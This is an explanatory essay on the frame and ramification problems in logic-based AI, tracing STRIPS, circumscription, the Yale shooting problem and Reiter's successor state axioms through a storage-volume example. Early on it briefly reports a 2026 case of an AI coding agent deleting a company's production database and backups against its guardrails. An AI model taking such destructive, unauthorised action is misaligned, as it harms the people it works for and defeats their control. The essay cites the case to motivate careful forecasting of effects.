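# The frame and ramification problems: predicting what an action changes, directly and indirectly

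## What a forecast of an action's effects must contain

An action leaves most things unchanged, and the frame problem is the difficulty of saying so in a formal description without listing every unchanged thing. An action also changes some things indirectly, because facts depend on one another, and the ramification problem is the difficulty of working out those changes. Both problems come from the branch of artificial intelligence that uses logic to reason about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* traces the name "frame problem" to a 1969 paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, and the first account of the ramification problem to work that Jeffrey Finger published in 1987. Anyone who has to approve a plan in advance faces both problems, whether the plan is to move a piano or delete files.

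### Three robots and a bomb

*Cognitive Wheels*, a 1980s essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, introduces the subject with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and chooses the action PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t), which means pulling the wagon out of the room at time t. The battery comes out in time, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. R1 had the bomb's position in its memory but failed to infer that whatever stands on a wagon moves with it. A forecast therefore has to include effects that nobody wrote into the description of the action, and a person or program has to derive them.

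Later in the essay, Dennett connects R1's failure with a 1971 proposal by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson that a planning program should assume an action changes only what its definition lists. The problem is that "you don't do just one thing", a remark Dennett credits to Garrett Hardin. If someone carries a plate of turkey to the table, a program following this rule will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen, because the definition of carrying mentions only the plate. A programmer can patch the definition, but then new cases will need patching.

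R1's designers decide that their next robot must deduce the side effects of its plans, and they build R1D1. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will make more revolutions than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb goes off. Both pieces of reasoning are sound. But the colour of the walls is a non-effect, and non-effects are so numerous that no robot has time to prove each one, so a usable forecast has to leave them out. The turning of the wheels is a real consequence of the pull, but it has no bearing on the battery.

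The designers therefore build R2D1 to label implications as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding one implication after another to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes. To label an implication, the robot first has to produce and examine it, which is the work the designers wanted to avoid. So a forecast has to select what matters without going through everything. Dennett asks for a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and he regards how anything could do that as a deep problem about knowledge rather than an annoyance in robotics.

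The story of these robots is fictional and proves nothing about real ones, but it is useful because it separates conflicting demands. The fix for R1's oversight causes R1D1 to fail. One can check two of the demands, deriving the indirect effects and leaving the non-effects alone, line by line on a small example. Selecting what is relevant is harder to check that way, because whoever writes a small example has already chosen what to include.

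### A volume, a database and its only backup

An invented storage system has one volume, v1, a unit of disk space that an operator can create or delete as a whole. Volume v1 holds two items: d, the live database behind a website, and b, the only backup of d. This arrangement is careless but realistic. In 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a volume that held a company's production database and its backups, as Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The company got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

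A *fluent* is a fact about the world that can change over time. The invented system has four sorts:

- Exists(v): volume v exists.
- On(x,v): item x has its place on volume v.
- Available(x): users and programs can read item x.
- SiteUp: the website answers its visitors.

Filling in v1, d and b gives six fluents: Exists(v1), On(d,v1), On(b,v1), Available(d), Available(b) and SiteUp. All six are true at the start. On(x,v) means that x's assigned place is on v, whether or not v still exists, so On(d,v1) can remain true after v1 is gone.

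A *state* is the truth values of all fluents at one moment. Each added two-valued fluent doubles the number of possible states. *Reasoning about Action and Change*, a survey by Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), gives the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible states. Describing the flip of one switch state by state would require going through all of them, although the flip changes only one bulb. People therefore describe an action by what it changes and hope to infer the rest without stating it.

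An *action* is something an agent can do that takes the world from one state to another. The storage system here has only one action, delete(v), which removes volume v. Its *precondition*, the condition that must hold for the action to be possible, is that Exists(v) is true. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe two ways to model the action "delete file F" when the file is missing. The modeller can forbid the action, or allow it and let it change nothing. The storage system follows the first, stricter approach.

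A *direct effect* is a change written into an action's description. The only direct effect in the description of delete(v) is that Exists(v) becomes false. The description rightly leaves out databases, backups and websites, because the programmer who writes a delete command cannot know what other people will keep on their volumes.

The connection to databases and websites comes from two facts that hold in every state: an item on a volume is available only if the volume exists, and the site is up only if d is available. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, v1 can exist while d is unavailable because its data is corrupt. Together, the two facts rule out 28 of the 64 combinations, including every one in which the site is up while d is unavailable.

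An *indirect effect*, or ramification, is a change that is absent from the action's description and follows from dependencies between fluents. *Ontology-based Representation and Reasoning on Process Models* (2014) defines the term in nearly these words and places the dependencies in general laws about the domain, such as the two facts just given. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the direct effect of walking into a room is that you are in the room, and an indirect effect is that your shirt is in the room too. Indirect effects in this sense happen at the same time as the direct effect and differ from it only in being causally derived. A real website might keep serving saved copies of its pages for some minutes after its database vanished, but the storage example ignores such delays and has only one state before the action and one after it.

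### The forecast for delete(v1)

The starting situation is called s0, and do(a,s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(delete(v1), s0) is the situation after someone has deleted v1. The textbook chapter *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds that a must be possible in s. Deleting v1 a second time is not possible because its precondition no longer holds, so do(delete(v1), do(delete(v1), s0)) does not name a situation.

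A forecast of delete(v1) assigns a truth value to each of the six fluents in do(delete(v1), s0). The precondition holds in s0, so the action can go ahead, and its direct effect makes Exists(v1) false. Deleting a volume does not move its contents elsewhere, so On(d,v1) and On(b,v1) stay true. By the first general fact, d and b are not available, because both are on v1 and v1 no longer exists. By the second, the site is down because d is not available.

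| Fluent | In s0 | In do(delete(v1), s0) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists(v1) | true | false | direct effect |
| On(d,v1) | true | true | unchanged |
| On(b,v1) | true | true | unchanged |
| Available(d) | true | false | indirect effect: d is on a volume that no longer exists |
| Available(b) | true | false | indirect effect: b is on the same volume |
| SiteUp | true | false | indirect effect: the site needs d |

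In the table, the site's failure is two steps from the deletion. No general fact connects the volume with the site, so somebody who traced consequences for only one step would have the database gone and the site still running. The loss of b is one step from the deletion but has no further consequence among the six fluents. Someone watching the website would notice that d had gone but would have no sign that b had gone too. The loss of b is worse, because b was there in case d was lost.

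The derivation also uses a non-change as a premise. To conclude that d becomes unavailable, we must know that d is still on v1 after the deletion, not just that it was there before. If an operator had moved d to another volume first, the same deletion would have left the site up. So we can't work out the changes first and consider what stays the same afterwards.

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) proves three properties of its method for updating a knowledge graph (a collection of facts joined to general rules) after an action: the indirect effects are exactly what follows logically from the updated facts, nothing changes without a cause, and a breach of a rule shows up as a contradiction. These properties can help in checking somebody else's forecast, such as a forecast of what deleting v1 changes. A forecaster who crosses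 out Exists(v1) and leaves the other five fluents alone has described an impossible state, with items available on a volume that does not exist. This is R1's mistake, and the general facts expose it. A forecaster who gets the other five entries right but marks On(b,v1) as false has described a state that breaks no rule, yet nothing in the deletion moved the backup. Only the requirement that every change have a cause catches that error.

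Sharafi and Shahbazi also treat unstated facts as unknown rather than false, which can affect a forecast. Suppose the operators know that b is available but have no record of which volume it is on. Deleting v1 destroys b if b was on it and otherwise leaves b unharmed, so the forecast should list Available(b) as "unknown". Listing it as "true" because nobody had recorded b among the contents of v1 would be a guess.

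### Side effects and the purpose of a plan

A *side effect* is any change, direct or indirect, that is not part of the plan's goal. Which changes count as side effects therefore depends on what the person deleting v1 wanted, which the table leaves out. The forecast is the same whatever the goal. If the aim was to stop paying for disk space, the disappearance of the volume is the goal, and the losses of d, b and the site are side effects. If the aim was to take the website offline for good, SiteUp becoming false is the goal, and the disappearance of the volume is a side effect, even though it is the action's only direct effect.

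Whether an effect is direct depends on how the modeller chose to describe the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the literature on action formalisms generally accepts the distinction between direct and indirect effects without question. It finds some support for the distinction in ordinary language, where verbs such as "to warm" and "to fill" take their meaning from the effects we conventionally attach to them. "Delete" is a verb of the same sort. But a modeller could also write a longer description of delete(v1) that includes the loss of both items and of the site. All four changes would then count as direct, and the forecast would not change.

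The longer description would take a lot of work to write and maintain. It would be correct only while d and b stayed on v1 and the site depended on d, and every other action that can make a database unavailable would need the same additions. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) traces the ramification problem to the huge task of explicitly stating all of an action's effects, which may be numerous and interdependent.

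### Three problems in one table

The frame problem is how to state that delete(v1) does not change On(d,v1), On(b,v1) or anything else it does not touch, without writing a separate sentence, called a frame axiom, for each fact. The ramification problem is how to derive the loss of d, b and the site from a description that mentions only the volume. The qualification problem is how to state everything delete(v1) needs in order to succeed. The list starts with the existence of v1 and could go on to include permissions, locks, network connections and more.

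Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call the ramification problem the dual of the frame problem because it concerns changes, rather than non-changes, that nobody should have to write down. In their view, the frame problem lies in how one encodes actions, not in which fluents one picks. They say the qualification problem arises earlier, as soon as one starts to build a model, because a model always leaves out part of the world. In their example, a switch lights a bulb provided that a conflict has not destroyed the power line.

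A solution to one of these problems can interfere with solving another, so it is risky to take them one at a time. The obvious answer to the frame problem is to assume by default that a fluent keeps its value unless the action's description mentions a change. For delete(v1), this default gives the right value for On(d,v1) but the wrong one for SiteUp. The description mentions neither fluent, so the default leaves both unchanged, but the deletion changes SiteUp indirectly. The default therefore needs an exception for any fluent that an action changes indirectly.

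## Persistence: what an action leaves unchanged

The frame problem first came up in a proof about a telephone call. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. In one of their sample plans, a person p looks up a friend q in the phone book and then dials the number. The goal is for p and q to be in conversation.

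The premises look sufficient. In the starting situation s0, p has a phone book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. After looking up q's number, p knows it. In any situation where p has a telephone and q is at home, dialling q's number puts the two in conversation.

But p dials in do(lookup, s0), the situation after looking up the number, so the rule applies only if q is at home and p has a telephone in that situation. The premises state both facts only for s0. They allow a world in which opening a phone book makes telephones disappear. A proof must hold in every world that fits its premises, so this one fails.

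McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the premise about looking up numbers to say that, after the lookup, q is still wherever q was before and p still has whatever p had. The proof then works, although they called these additions, which are frame axioms, "quite ad hoc". Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, objected that nothing guarantees that people or possessions stay put while somebody consults a phone book. The friend may go out for milk, for example. So a frame axiom can be false as a general law as well as tedious to write.

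### How many frame axioms?

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. The exact number is a little lower, because a pair needs no frame axiom if the action changes the fluent. In the storage system, delete(v1) changes four of the six fluents, so it needs only two frame axioms, for On(d,v1) and On(b,v1). The next table shows how many axioms larger systems need if each action changes three fluents.

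| Actions (n) | Fluents (m) | Pairs (mn) | Changes | Frame axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 300 | 99,700 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 9,997,000 |

The number of changes grows with the number of actions, but the number of frame axioms grows with the product of actions and fluents. Adding one fluent to the system in the middle row means checking it against 100 actions. General statements help somewhat. "Deleting a volume leaves every item's assigned place unchanged" covers both of the On facts, and would cover a thousand more. But the axiom writer still needs one general statement for each pairing of a kind of action with a kind of fluent, and has to get the exceptions right in every one.

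McCarthy and Hayes sketched two solutions, and researchers tried both. The first was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that the others stay the same. Programming languages already work this way, since assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others unchanged. The second was to add an operator "normally" to the logic, so that a rule could hold unless something was known to interfere. They warned that this idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

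### STRIPS copies what it does not change

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) took the first way, using the rule that Dennett later illustrated with the plate of turkey. The paper describes a planning program for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. An earlier planner by Cordell Green had treated planning as proving a single theorem. It needed an axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Green's program might also have to prove again, after every move it considered, that a given box was still in its place.

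STRIPS represents the world as a list of sentences. Each action description has a precondition, a *delete list* of sentences that may no longer be true after the action, and an *add list* of sentences that become true. To predict an action's result, the program copies the old list, removes whatever matches the delete list and inserts the add list. If the robot goes from a to b, the program removes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". It copies the sentences about the boxes unchanged, so the boxes have the same positions in the new list.

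This removes the need for frame axioms and for proving that things have not changed. It also lets the theorem prover handle only questions within one state, such as whether a precondition holds, while a separate search tries out sequences of actions. Drew McDermott later gave the name "sleeping dog" strategy to this way of updating, in which a program leaves alone whatever an action does not touch.

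For delete(v1), the precondition is Exists(v1), the delete list contains Exists(v1) and the add list is empty. The other five fluents stay on the program's list, although three of them, Available(d), Available(b) and SiteUp, are now false.

Nilsson and Fikes had anticipated part of this difficulty. If the list contains the sentence that box B1 is next to box B2, the program may have derived it from the boxes' positions, and should delete it when either box moves. They therefore divided relations into primitive and derived ones, and required each derived sentence to be stored with a record of the primitive sentences it depends on. Deleting any of those also deletes the derived sentence. This works for boxes because their positions determine whether they are next to each other, but Available(d) can't be derived from the existence of v1, because d may be corrupt and unreadable even when v1 exists.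 Available(d) therefore has to be primitive, and whoever writes the delete list has to remember to include it.

A general fact that conflicts with the wrong entries may not expose the mistake, because STRIPS can delete that fact too. Suppose the list also contains the sentence "an item on a volume is available only if the volume exists". STRIPS deletes every sentence that mentions something on the delete list or a more general form of it. This sentence mentions the existence of volumes, so STRIPS deletes it along with Exists(v1), and the three wrong entries stay. Nilsson and Fikes knew that their rule would sometimes delete too much, but accepted this because they wanted a guarantee that a consistent list would stay consistent. The resulting list is consistent, but it describes a storage system with a working database on a deleted disk.

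### Rules with unlisted exceptions

Copying happens outside the logic, in the program. Someone who wants to prove that a plan is safe needs persistence as a premise, and classical logic has no good way to state it. Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The premise "no action changes any fluent" contradicts the fact that delete(v1) makes Exists(v1) false, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the premise is instead "no action changes any fluent except in the following cases", nobody can use it without first proving that none of the cases applies, and the list of cases must be complete when it is written.

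Such lists never stay complete for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a frame axiom that says moving an object does not change its colour. The axiom fails if someone moves an object into a pot of paint. People would like to use the axiom without having to anticipate this exception, and to withdraw its conclusion only in that case once they discover it.

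*Nonmonotonic reasoning* allows this because it lets a reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion after learning a new fact. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott gave an example in 1986. A student who normally meets an adviser on Thursday afternoons expects a meeting next Thursday. The student can't deduce that next Thursday will be normal, but assumes it will be. The student drops that assumption on learning that the adviser will be away.

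John McCarthy's version is *circumscription*. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, started from the observation that people and programs often have to jump to the conclusion that the things they can show to have a property are the only things that have it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied this to the frame problem, with abnormality as the property. The law of persistence becomes:

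Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s) → Holds(f, do(a,s))

In words, if fluent f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to doing a in s, then f is still true afterwards. The formula alone does not establish that any fluent persists, because we would still have to prove the "not abnormal" condition for every fluent and every action. Circumscription avoids these separate proofs by assuming as little abnormality as the axioms allow.

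A *model* is a complete way for things to be that makes all the axioms true. Each model has a set of abnormal triples (f,a,s). A model is *minimal* if no other model's set is a proper subset of its own. Circumscription permits exactly the conclusions that are true in every minimal model.

For one deletion this gives the same result as STRIPS. Leaving aside the two general facts about availability, the axioms force only one abnormality, that of Exists(v1) when somebody deletes v1 in s0. A model with only that abnormality exists, so it is minimal, and in it the other five fluents keep their values without any frame axioms.

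### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on three events in a row. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires the gun at a person. Later writers call the victim Fred. The axioms are:

1. Fred is alive in s0.
2. After Load, in any situation, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded in a situation s, then Alive is abnormal with respect to Shoot in s, and Fred is dead after Shoot.
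4. The law of persistence given above.

Let s1 be the situation after loading, s2 the one after waiting and s3 the one after shooting. No axiom makes anything abnormal with respect to Wait, which represents a period when nothing of interest happens. People expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die.

Working forwards from s0 gives the expected model. Fred is alive in s0, and nothing forces Alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so he is alive in s1. The gun is loaded in s1 by axiom 2. Nothing forces an abnormality during the wait, so in s2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then makes Alive abnormal with respect to Shoot, and Fred is dead in s3.

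Hanks and McDermott then built a second model by working backward from the shot. They assumed that Alive is normal with respect to the shot, so Fred survives. By the contrapositive of axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded in s2. But it was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4, Loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting.

| | Fred dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | alive | alive |
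| s1, after Load | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after Wait | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after Shoot | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| Abnormality along the way | Alive, at Shoot in s2 | Loaded, at Wait in s1 |

(The gun is still loaded after the fatal shot because no axiom mentions that firing empties it.)

Every model has at least one of the two abnormalities in the last row. If the gun is loaded in s2, axiom 3 makes Alive abnormal with respect to the shot. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes Loaded abnormal with respect to the wait. Each of the two models has only one of these abnormalities, and not the same one, so neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, and both models are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in both models, so it establishes that Fred is alive in s2 but not whether he is alive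 in s3.

Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets would not break the tie, since there is one on each side. In other cases counting favours the wrong model. Suppose the storage system also has a Wait action, and an operator waits and then deletes v1. Suppose also that the description of the deletion includes the losses, in the style of axiom 3, so that deleting a volume makes every item on it unavailable and takes the site down if d is among them. The expected model has four abnormalities, all at the deletion: Exists(v1), Available(d), Available(b) and SiteUp. In another minimal model, d stops being on v1 during the wait. This adds an abnormality for On(d,v1) but removes two, because d stays available and the site stays up, so the total is three. A reviewer who took the model with the fewest abnormalities would approve the deletion, on the ground that the database will no longer be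 on v1 when the volume is deleted.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they rewrote the example in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic, and again when they used a different notation for time. They had expected trouble only where two default rules conflict, as when Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both. The shooting example has only one default, but assuming normality at one moment forces an abnormality at another.

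### Preferring later changes

The expected model came from working forwards in time, so an obvious repair is to prefer models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott credit the idea of these "chronologically minimal" models to Yoav Shoham, and report that Vladimir Lifschitz had devised a form of circumscription that can express this preference.

Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* gives a precise version. One model is at least as good as another if each change in the first either also occurs in the second or comes after a change in the second that the first lacks. The comparison therefore depends on the first moment at which the two histories differ. If the changes in one model at that moment are a proper subset of those in the other, that model is better, whatever happens later. In the shooting example, the histories first differ during the wait, when the gun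 becomes unloaded in one and nothing changes in the other. The history with no change is better, and in that history Fred dies.

Kautz also described a case where the method fails. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. Assuming that changes come as late as possible implies that the car was in the lot until just before he found out. But a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked, and he has no reason to prefer the later time. In the storage system, an operator who finds d unreadable at nine o'clock would conclude by the same reasoning that a copy made at half past eight must be good, and could then restore a bad copy.

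The preference also breaks down when a change is certain to happen at an unknown date. If all we know is that a disk will fail some day, for every model there is a better one in which it fails later, so no model is minimal. Kautz avoids this by giving the unknown date a name, which keeps it fixed when models are compared. He had no such remedy for the car. He concluded that the purely temporal method often works because causes come before their effects, and that a proper treatment of persistence needs a richer theory of causation.

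Hanks and McDermott made a more general objection. Circumscription was supposed to be one simple device that would work for any subject. If someone must first decide which models are right and then find a formula that selects them, that decision determines the conclusions and the formula adds little. This seems right as a point about explanation, but it matters less to someone who only wants correct predictions and has a criterion that produces them.

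### Minimising causes, and Baker's method

Another repair is to minimise the set of causal facts instead of the set of changes. McCarthy included Lifschitz's causality axioms for the shooting problem as an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). A theory of this type includes explicit causal facts, such as that loading causes the gun to be loaded and that shooting, which has a loaded gun as its precondition, causes Fred not to be alive. A fluent changes only when a successful action causes the change.

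The method works because the causal facts do not mention particular situations. "Shooting causes death" stays in the set whether or not anybody dies. A model in which the gun unloads itself must contain the further fact that waiting causes guns to unload, and adding this fact does not remove the one about shooting. Its set of causes is the expected set plus one, so the model isn't minimal.

The stolen car is still hard for such a theory to explain, because the theory's vocabulary doesn't include the real cause, a thief. If waiting is the only action that occurred, the theory can account for the missing car only by adding a causal fact that waiting makes cars disappear. But then the car disappears during the first wait, which is no more reasonable than its disappearing during the last.

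Andrew Baker kept McCarthy's abnormalities but changed what may vary when they are minimised. *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* compares models that agree on what is true in each situation but may differ on which situation an action leads to. Baker also needs an axiom stating that a situation exists for every consistent combination of fluents, so that the situation an action should lead to is always available.

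In the unwanted model, the arrow for Wait leads from a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded to one where he is alive and the gun is not loaded. Redirecting the arrow to a situation where he is alive and the gun is loaded removes the abnormality of waiting. It adds no new abnormality, because shooting in that situation was already abnormal even though nobody had shot there. The unwanted model is therefore not minimal. As with minimising causes, the death of anyone shot with a loaded gun counts as an abnormality in every model, and unloading the gun no longer avoids it.

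Baker gave a criterion of correctness for the shooting problem and showed that his method meets it. He also compared his method with rival ones on an example with ramifications and an example of reasoning backwards in time. The method's drawback is its complexity. The axiom about the existence of situations is easy to write for the shooting example, but in general it requires a third-order formula, which is far beyond what ordinary theorem provers handle.

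### The frame default

An older proposal had gone untested while these repairs were appearing. Reiter had included a "frame default" in his 1978 survey of default reasoning, *On Reasoning by Default*, and in 1980 he gave a full logic for such rules. Lifschitz (2015) recounts what happened to the ​proposal in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Roughly, the rule is that if x has property R before an action, and it is consistent to assume that x still has R afterwards, we conclude that it does. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. We conclude by the frame default that Alice is still inside, and by a matching default for negative facts that Carol is still outside. We can't conclude the same about Bob, because his being outside would contradict the effect of entering.

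After the shooting problem, researchers came to doubt that default logic could solve the frame problem. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had put McCarthy's abnormality axioms into default logic and added a default that things are not abnormal. They had not tested Reiter's rule, the frame default, so their result did not refute it.

The frame default alone does not rule out unwanted conclusions. Suppose the effect of shooting is an ordinary implication: if the gun is loaded in s2, Fred is not alive in s3. One may then apply the default to Fred first and conclude that he is still alive in s3. By contraposition, the gun is unloaded in s2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded. This yields the unwanted conclusion that the gun became unloaded before the shot and Fred survived.

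What removes it is a change in how one writes effects. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog are very similar to Reiter's defaults. Work on logic programming then led Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz to a notation in which every effect is a one-way rule. With time points 1, 2 and 3 for the situations s1, s2 and s3, the part of the shooting story that matters is:

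- Loaded(2) ← Loaded(1), not ¬Loaded(2)
- Alive(3) ← Alive(2), not ¬Alive(3)
- ¬Alive(3) ← Loaded(2)

The arrow means "if", and "not" in front of a statement means that the rules give no way to derive it. The gun is loaded at time 1. No rule yields ¬Loaded(2) from what is known, so the first line gives Loaded(2). The third line then gives ¬Alive(3), which blocks the second line. A program cannot use the third line in reverse to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded, so it never derives the alternative outcome in which he survives.

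The frame default does not solve the stolen car problem, however. If we add the fact that the car is gone at time 1000, the default implies that it was still in the lot up to time 999, which is Kautz's unreasonable conclusion again. This may be tolerable for approving a plan, since the approver reasons forwards from a known state, but it is much less tolerable for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

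A separate group, Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Reiter himself, did not use defaults. They used the descriptions of actions to generate ordinary axioms stating what must have happened if a fluent has changed. This approach led to Reiter's successor state axioms. Lifschitz recalls that by 1987 this work had made defaults look unnecessary. Nobody had used the frame default to describe a particular domain, and there was no known software that could reason with it.

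Later programs called answer set solvers changed this by computing every consistent set of conclusions from rules like those above. In 2001 Monica Nogueira and colleagues described the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in space. Users could check whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts of the system failed. Under one of the program's rules, a frame default, a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can derive otherwise.

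Lifschitz explains why the developers chose the frame default over axioms about what must have happened. Flipping a switch on the shuttle had many consequences, but the developers wrote down only the direct one, that the switch changes position, and derived the rest from rules describing how the system was wired. The frame default allows this because a derived change blocks persistence just as a listed one does. Extending the axioms to actions with indirect effects was not straightforward.

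## Completeness: the assumption behind Reiter's solution

Haas, Schubert and Reiter reasoned from a change back to the actions that could have caused it. Schubert explains the method with an example adapted from Haas. A robot holding an object B walks across a room, and we want to prove that it still holds B afterwards. We have an axiom that a robot stops holding an object only if it puts the object down or drops it. If the robot no longer held B, its last action would have been putting B down or dropping it. But its last action was walking, so it still holds B.

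Schubert calls such an axiom *explanation closure* because it closes the list of possible explanations for one kind of change. It replaces the separate frame axioms for walking, painting and every other action that doesn't affect the robot's grip. The proof uses only classical logic, so there are no minimal models to choose between. Schubert (1994) handles the Yale shooting problem the same way in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*. A gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its cylinder. Nobody does any of these during the wait, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it.

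Schubert wrote his closure axioms by hand, as facts about a particular domain. Edwin Pednault had found a way to generate frame axioms mechanically from descriptions of actions, but his method produced about one axiom for each pair of action and fluent. In a 1991 paper, Raymond Reiter combined mechanical generation with closed lists of causes, which he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the paper's title.

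### From effect axioms to successor state axioms

An *effect axiom* gives the conditions under which an action makes a fluent true or false. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, use the fluent Broken(x) as their example. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, and so does exploding a bomb next to it. Repairing an object makes it not broken. Reiter's method starts by collecting the effect axioms for a fluent into two conditions:

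- γ⁺(a,s): doing a in s makes the fluent true. For Broken(x), this means that a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or that a is the explosion of a bomb next to x.
- γ⁻(a,s): doing a in s makes the fluent false. For Broken(x), this means that a is a repair of x.

If F(s) means that fluent F is true in situation s, the effect axioms now fit on two lines:

1. γ⁺(a,s) → F(do(a,s))
2. γ⁻(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))

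These leave open what happens to F when neither condition holds, which is the frame problem again. Reiter then makes the *completeness assumption*: the causes of change written into the model are all the causes there are. This adds two explanation closure axioms:

3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a,s)) → γ⁺(a,s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a,s)) → γ⁻(a,s)

In words, F becomes true only through a listed cause of its being true, and becomes false only through a listed cause of its being false. From the four lines we get one formula, the *successor state axiom* for F, in which ≡ means "if and only if":

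F(do(a,s)) ≡ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))

So F is true after action a if and only if a makes it true, or it was already true and a does not make it false.

To prove this, first suppose that γ⁺ holds. Then F is true after a, by line 1. Now suppose that F was true before a and γ⁻ does not hold. By line 4, F cannot have become false, so it is still true. For the other direction, suppose that F is true after a. By line 2, γ⁻ does not hold. If F was true before a, we therefore have F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s). If F was false before a, it has become true, so γ⁺ holds by line 3.

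All of this applies only to actions possible in s. The two conditions must also never both hold, or the effect axioms would contradict each other. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) shows that the closure axioms are frame axioms in another form. Line 4, for example, is logically equivalent to the statement that a true fluent stays true after every action that does not make it false. One formula can cover so many cases because the variable a ranges over all actions.

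In the storage system, suppose that operators can also create volumes, with an action create(v). If creating v is the only way to make Exists(v) true and deleting v is the only way to make it false, the axiom is:

Exists(v, do(a,s)) ≡ a = create(v) ∨ (Exists(v,s) ∧ a ≠ delete(v))

Waiting is neither create(v1) nor delete(v1), so the formula reduces to "v1 exists afterwards if and only if it existed before". The axiom doesn't mention waiting, and the same reduction works for any other action that neither creates nor deletes v1. The reduction requires *unique names axioms*, because otherwise "wait" could be another name for delete(v1). These axioms state that actions with different names are different, and that delete(v1) and delete(v2) are the same action only if v1 and v2 are the same volume.

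A system with 50 actions and 200 fluents could need up to 10,000 frame axioms, but Reiter's method needs only 200 successor state axioms. Soutchanski's count raises the 10,000 to 20,000, because staying true and staying false can require separate frame axioms, and the 200 to 250, because each action needs a precondition axiom. The 250 does not include the unique names axioms, which must distinguish 1,225 pairs of actions, but a program can write those axioms without knowing anything about the domain.

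Having fewer axioms helps only if each one is reasonably short, since anyone can join 10,000 frame axioms with "and" and call the result one axiom. Successor state axioms stay short because few actions affect any given fluent. If each of the 50 actions changes three fluents, the 200 axioms contain only 150 causes in total. Adding another such action means editing three axioms, whereas the older method required 197 new frame axioms.

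### Regression

Successor state axioms also provide a way to answer questions about the future. *Regression* replaces a question about the situation after an action with an equivalent question about the situation before it. Suppose an operator plans to wait and then create a second volume, v2, and wants to know whether v1 will still exist. The question is whether this is true:

Exists(v1, do(create(v2), do(wait, s0)))

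By the axiom for Exists, v1 exists after create(v2) if create(v2) is the same action as create(v1), or if v1 exists after the wait and create(v2) is not delete(v1). Since create(v2) is neither create(v1) nor delete(v1), the question reduces to Exists(v1, do(wait, s0)). Applying the axiom again reduces this to Exists(v1, s0), which the operator can check by looking.

Each step removes one action. Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved that the final question always has the same answer as the original one, and that answering it requires only the unique names axioms and the facts about s0. Regression can also show that a plan is impossible before anyone runs it. For example, deleting v1 twice requires v1 to exist after the first deletion. By the axiom, v1 would still exist only if delete(v1) were the same action as create(v1) or differed from itself, and neither is possible.

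The facts about s0 need not be complete. If nobody knows whether a vase is fragile, the axiom for Broken leaves open whether dropping the vase will break it. Schubert points out that with circumscription we would instead conclude that the vase does not break, and therefore that it was not fragile.

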